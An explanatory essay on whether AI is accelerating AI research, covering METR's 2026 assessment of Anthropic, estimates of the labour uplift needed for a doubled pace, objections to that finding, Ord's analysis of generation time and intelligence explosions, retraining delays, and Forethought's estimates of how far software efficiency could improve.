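The staff surveys give a much shorter wait. As uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually good for its release date. At that rate, going from an uplift of 4 to 20 would take nine months. Using the surveys instead of the trials therefore shortens the wait by about two years, though both calculations assume the same kind of growth.

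### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic as a whole. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on test scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

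The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Analysts look for an acceleration by fitting one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview model, reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. METR, which also had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

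After weighing the other evidence, most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so gaining twice as many points a year means effective compute doubles in half the time. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would now be growing a hundredfold a year.

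METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, again with wide uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't have kept it going this long. The growth law supports this. A one-off improvement raises the level of software, but ideas then get harder to find, and progress slows again unless some input keeps growing faster than before.

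AI help could plausibly be that input. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish in early 2026, but by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. Staff told METR that AI still contributed mainly as an assistant.

Anthropic's own analysis gave a similar figure. In August the company publicly reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a companion review of the August report, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already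 crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

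### How much extra labour a doubled pace requires

To double the pace of total progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Software supplies only part of total progress, so it would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, making software progress three times as fast takes nine times the labour.

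Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of 2 to 3 for software to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because several months of faster progress have used up some of the easier ideas. She compares such an uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

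Forethought's values help explain that doubt. The table assumes that software accounts for half of normal progress, that AI causes the entire speed-up, and that no easy ideas have been used up.

| Speed-up in total progress | Speed-up in software progress | How much faster each researcher must work | Or how many times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 7 |
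| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 214 |

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the result surprisingly close to her own estimate of 10. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

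Cotra adds that the uplift must keep growing for progress to continue at the new pace. Suppose labour and compute are equally important, staff grows 2.3-fold a year and compute grows 3.3-fold. For software to keep improving twice as fast as before, total research labour would have to grow more than 17-fold a year. Hiring would supply a factor of 2.3, so AI would have to make each employee about 7.6 times as productive every year. In Anthropic's early surveys, the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies growth of about 7.3-fold a year. If the surveys are even roughly right, the uplift has been growing fast enough, but software progress would slow again if that growth slowed.

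### Objections to the doubled pace

80,000 Hours considers Ord's alternative reading of the test scores the strongest criticism of METR's result. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The labour uplift needed to explain it then falls from 9 to about 3, much closer to outside estimates.

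The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were just the part of METR's case that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly always found a speed-up of about 2. Those checks make a simple statistical mistake unlikely. They are weaker evidence against Ord's objection, because a one-off jump could appear in most versions of the same data.

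Comparisons with other companies weaken the result somewhat, because Anthropic has sped up less relative to its rivals than relative to its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests. Across all companies, the best score on Epoch AI's public index rose steadily by 14 points a year after September 2024. But public scores leave out unreleased models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but the internal models rule that out.

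The index has also sped up before without much help from automated research. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started to build reasoning models and use more reinforcement learning. A doubled pace can therefore come from a new training method. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it mostly avoids counting that earlier acceleration again, but another new method could have contributed in late 2025. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role then.

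Karthik Tadepalli checked the speed-up against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced. But ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't resolve his suspicion about experiment compute, which is a separate input. AI's share of the speed-up could therefore still be well below 80%.

The index is also limited to tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on less tidy work may not have sped up as much. It can miss real gains, too. METR notes that AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that had been open for decades.

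### Why progress can speed up when r is below 1

Even if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, r could still be below 1. The threshold of 1 applies only after full automation, when labour grows in step with software. Until then, labour can grow much faster than software as AI takes over more tasks, so a company's progress can accelerate for years.

The table below models a company with fixed compute and staff, using Kwa's rule that labour grows as 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share of tasks. Each row covers one doubling of software. I set λα to 0.3 and β to 0.5 or 0.25, so r is 0.6 or 1.2.

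| Tasks automated during the doubling | Growth in research labour | Doubling time afterwards relative to before, r = 0.6 | Same, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 95% | 4-fold | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| From 95% to 99% | 5-fold | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| All tasks already automated | 2-fold | 1.15 | 0.97 |

Software doublings get shorter while AI takes over the last tasks, whether r is 0.6 or 1.2. After that, they start to lengthen if r is 0.6 and keep shortening, though much more slowly, if r is 1.2. An observer who saw only the first two rows would find acceleration in both cases, and could use its size to tell them apart only if they also knew how quickly AI was taking over tasks and how much each new task added to research labour.

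Anthropic is still in that transition, with people directing most of the research. Its compute and staff are also growing, and the best available figures for AI's effect on its researchers range from 1.6 (Greenblatt) to 12 (the Slack polls). METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in the result. Its finding is good evidence that partial automation can speed up AI research substantially, and it makes forecasts with little early uplift look too slow. But a measured doubling of the pace is compatible with either value of r in the table, so it doesn't show that software doubling times would keep getting shorter after AI had taken over the remaining work.

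## Training time and the limits of software

If software doublings kept shortening after full automation, they would soon take less time than training a model. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 70% as long as the one before, the tenth would take about a week, while a frontier training run takes about three months.

The growth law can't represent this conflict, because in it every software improvement immediately adds research labour. In practice, many improvements help only after the company has trained a new model with them. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a speaker, where the volume rises in steps because sound takes time to travel. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second and a smooth curve describes the result well enough, but in AI development the steps can last months.

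### Generation time and doubling time

Ord links generation time, the length of one round of AI building better AI, to doubling time with this formula:

D_n = T_n / log2(A_n / A_(n−1))

T_n is the length of round n, A_n is AI's capability at the end of it, and D_n is the doubling time during it. The logarithm is the number of times capability doubled in the round. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first three multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16.

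| Round | Gain in capability | Number of doublings | Generation time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 4-fold | 2 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 16-fold | 4 | 3 months | 0.75 months |

Doubling time halves with each round, while generation time stays fixed. In a continuous model, successive doublings taking 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on would make capability infinite after six months. With three-month rounds, the company has finished only two rounds by then, and capability has grown eightfold. If each round's gain continues to be the square of the previous one, capability grows about 33,000-fold in a year. This growth is extremely fast, but capability remains finite at every later date.

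### When growth can reach infinity

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Second, capability must grow without bound as the generations continue.

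Capability can exceed every finite level within a finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper bound. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, it stays below the bound however many rounds there are. The two conditions are also sufficient. If both hold and the generation times add up to six months, capability passes any given level after finitely many rounds, all of which finish before the six months are over.

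Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the first round takes three months and round n takes 1/n as long, the first four rounds last 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months. A million rounds fit into about 43 months, but the total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so capability is finite at any given date even if each round multiplies it by an enormous and growing factor. If each round is instead 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many fit into 30 months, and capability reaches infinity by then even if every round adds only the same small amount.

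In the growth law, any growth exponent above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that other continuous equations can produce faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. In one example, the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A. Such growth is rare among continuous models, but it is the normal result once each round has a minimum length.

### The phases of an explosion

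Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops, such as an AI agent redesigning its tools, take only seconds, but they change a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of printing circuits on chips could take decades.

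If generation time stops falling and each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential. Ord therefore expects that an explosion might have these phases:

0. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
1. AI takes over more of the research and generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
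3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose software doubles every round, the first round takes 13 weeks, and each later one is 10% shorter until rounds reach a minimum of one week. Phase 1, in which rounds are still getting shorter, lasts about 28 months and contains 25 doublings. After that, software doubles every week. It would complete 88 doublings, the median distance to the limits in Forethought's simulation, about 42 months from the start. With no minimum, it would take 30 months. The minimum therefore adds about a year, all of it after the first 28 months.

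### What training time does to a forecast of a few years

The theorem covers infinitely many rounds, but a takeoff forecast may cover only a dozen. Ord acknowledges that a real explosion would run into finite limits, which could make these mathematical categories less useful. The process with three-month rounds and squared gains can never reach infinity, yet it would complete 88 doublings in its seventh round, within 21 months. Ord also points out that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. If it made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of human-only progress.

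The delay itself has a larger effect on short forecasts. We can estimate this effect by adding a fixed generation time to Forethought's simulation. We assume that AI researchers improve software continuously but become more productive only when a new model arrives, which happens every three months. The table uses the simulation's median values for everything except r, the returns to software research.

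| Starting r | Doublings in the first year, gains used at once | Doublings in the first year, new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 35 | 23 |
| 2.4 | 82 | 55 |

While the researchers wait for a new model, ideas get harder to find and the workforce doesn't grow, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1.2, the wait cuts the first year's progress from 4.4 years' worth to 2.9. If a new model arrived every month, there would be 31 doublings, or 3.9 years' worth of progress. The delay matters much less if r is 0.6, because the larger workforce then adds little.

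This test is rough. It understates the speed of progress by delaying every improvement until a new model arrives, although companies can use better tools or cheaper ways of running a model immediately. It also overstates the speed by putting every discovery into the next model to arrive, although a discovery made during a training run may come too late for that run.

Generation time also limits what we can infer from recent growth. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth law would suggest that capability was on course to become infinite within a finite time. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would still be finite at every future date. Ord wants AI companies to track generation times carefully and suggests that governments might require them to report the figures, especially for pretraining and reinforcement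 learning.

In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. The theorem only partly supports that view. It makes infinite growth less plausible, but few forecasters expected it. The theorem also allows years of very rapid acceleration.

### Spending software gains on shorter training

A company can shorten the delay by making training more efficient. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much capability progress a company would give up to shorten training as the rest of its research speeds up.

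In his note, Davidson treats each generation as a period of software research followed by a training run. To double the pace of progress, the company must halve both. On his rough estimate, software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. One more doubling halves the training run, so the pace of overall progress doubles after six software doublings instead of five. Acceleration takes about 20% longer but doesn't stop. The delay is proportionally larger in the most explosive scenarios. If a single software doubling would have doubled the pace without training runs, the company needs two with them.

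Davidson and Houlden later added this to Forethought's simulation. If the pace used to double after N software doublings, it now doubles after N + 1. In the original simulation, each doubling takes 2^x times as long as the last, where x = p(1/r − 1) and p is the effect of extra labour on the pace of research. The new version replaces x with:

x / (1 + |x|)

The absolute value lets the formula cover slowing progress too. As research slows, the company can lengthen its training runs, so overall progress slows more gradually.

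| r | p | Doubling ratio without retraining | Doubling ratio with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.149 | 1.122 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.966 | 0.968 |
| 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.886 | 0.902 |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.740 | 0.811 |

At the median values, the pace doubles after 21 software doublings instead of 20, so retraining barely matters. It matters more in the bottom row, which combines the highest r and p in Forethought's ranges.

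Including retraining hardly changes the results. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of ten years in one is 19% with retraining and 17% without. These slight increases look odd, because retraining should weaken an explosion. Gentler slowdowns may contribute, but differences this small could also come from the random draws.

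This version doesn't address Ord's objection, because it has no minimum training time. With r at 2.4, research eventually becomes 34 times as fast as it was just after full automation. A training run that started at three months would have to shrink to less than three days. Efficiency gains could shorten the run that much, using only about five of more than 50 software doublings. But the company may not be able to complete all the other steps of building and testing a new model that quickly. The earlier Forethought note also assumes that training can run in parallel on enough chips, and warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if it can't.

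### Why other estimates find a larger delay

A spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much larger slowdown. It starts when AI research has just become fully automated, software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, and the latest training run took 100 days. The table shows how many months pass from that point until the equations reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Training initially takes 100 days | Training initially takes 30 days |
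|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion last roughly three times as long with 100-day runs and twice as long with 30-day runs. Davidson explains that the simple calculation gives a smaller delay because it assumes the company has been shortening its training runs as research sped up. In the spreadsheet, research is already ten times as fast, but training still takes as long as before. The spreadsheet's larger delay is therefore more realistic if full automation arrives suddenly. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already shortened to about a month, or companies can make large gains without training new models from scratch.

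Some of the slowdown probably comes from how the spreadsheet divides compute. It gives all of the compute to software research when there is no retraining, but splits it equally between research and training when there is. Halving the research effort would by itself roughly double the time needed, which is about the entire slowdown in the 30-day case.

Takeoff became somewhat slower when the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August 2026, a less reassuring result than Davidson and Houlden's. The project doesn't explain why its result differs from Forethought's, but the two models handle training differently. The AI Futures Model simulates the leading AI's training run, so new software can't improve that AI until it is used in a run. Forethought's variant automatically shortens training when research speeds up.

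They also measure different things. Forethought's estimate of the chance of three years of progress in one year depends mostly on the initial speed-up, and Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the early pace already allows for training time. The AI Futures Project measures the time between milestones, and a fixed delay matters most when that time is short. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, adjusted his own forecast further to allow for other sequential steps that might be missing from the model. He gave a 25% probability to there being a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

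### How far software can improve

Training time affects how fast software improves, while the limits of software determine how much it can improve. Davidson and Houlden reached Forethought's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude for this possible improvement by comparing AI with the human brain.

They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 calculations to train, and that it will then match a human expert's output using the same amount of compute. It would therefore learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Because both figures are uncertain, they give a range of 100 to 1 million times.

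They then estimate how much more efficient learning could become than it is in humans.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10- to 100,000-fold | Calculation from AI training |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold | Rough share of an expert's waking life |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold | Guess |
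| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold | Guess |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3- to 10-fold | Rough extrapolation from human differences |
| Better learning algorithms | 3- to 30-fold | Guess |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3- to 10-fold | Guess |

The largest item comes from a rule for training language models, which is to use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, an adjustable number that stores part of what the model has learned. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, which play a similar role, but it receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years if it takes in one per second. If the same rule applied to the brain, a smaller brain with far more data could learn as much with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. This estimate is very uncertain because the brain may follow a completely different rule.

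Multiplying the lower figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the upper ones gives about 14. The four guesses account for half of the 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some items might count the same improvement twice. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16.

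### Whether the range is too narrow

Readers of the paper questioned the range as well as the individual guesses. One noticed that Davidson and Houlden had added the upper figures incorrectly, getting 12 orders of magnitude instead of 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the reduced figure at 10, even though the correct total was a hundred times larger. This shows how much the upper end depends on judgement.

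The same reader doubted that 14 was so extreme, since transistor costs had fallen by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution produced, so they had more room to improve. He roughly estimated that computing hardware could become only 6 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching a physical limit, unless engineers made computation reversible. That limit applies to hardware, so it is only a loose comparison for software.

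Past software progress may also be a poor guide to how much AI could still improve. Davidson and Houlden point out that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would far exceed any improvement on record. Epoch AI found a hundredfold gain in efficiency over three years for models at the level of GPT-2, and no gain much larger than that over any period. But those figures measure how little compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of ability, while the range in the simulation describes how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute. A model can shrink only so far before it can't do the task at all, and Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument against a higher limit.

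Raising the upper end by six orders of magnitude, as Davidson did in his earlier test, has the largest effect on the extreme outcomes. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rises from about zero to around 10%.

Progress might also stop well before software reaches its theoretical limits, and Ord lists several possible reasons. The best possible neural network might be much less capable than the best possible AI with the same compute, and the training data might lack information about some subjects. The AI that starts the process might also have flaws that prevent it from getting very far.

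Data is a particular concern because better teaching material accounts for up to 2.5 of the orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that once AI surpasses people, it must create better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, since reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. Ord is less sure that this will work for every task. Much recent progress has come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI might stop improving at other tasks even with unlimited effective compute. If so, the limits could be much closer in some fields than in others.

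### If returns stay high until close to the limit

The effect of the distance to the limits depends on whether r falls steadily, as in Forethought's simulation, or barely falls until software is close to them. The table compares steady decline with the extreme case in which r stays at 1.2 until software reaches the limit. The other inputs are at their medians.

| Distance to the limits, in years of recent AI progress | First-year progress if r falls steadily | First-year progress if r stays at 1.2 | Time to reach the limit if r stays at 1.2 |
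|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 years | 6 years | 9 months |
| 11 | 4.4 years | 11 years | 10.5 months |
| 16 | 5.1 years | 16 years | 11 months |

If r falls steadily, moving the limits from 6 years' worth of progress away to 16 adds less than two years' worth of progress in the first year. If r stays at 1.2, the same change adds ten, because software reaches the limits within the year in either case. Uncertainty about the limits therefore matters much more if r doesn't fall.

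But software can cover those distances so quickly only if nothing else slows it down. In the middle case, the last doubling takes about 13 hours, far less than any frontier training run. If AI researchers improve only when a new model arrives every three months, a constant r of 1.2 gives about 26 software doublings (3.2 years of progress) in the first year, compared with 23 (2.9 years) if r falls steadily. A fixed training time therefore removes nearly all of the first-year difference that the limits would otherwise make.
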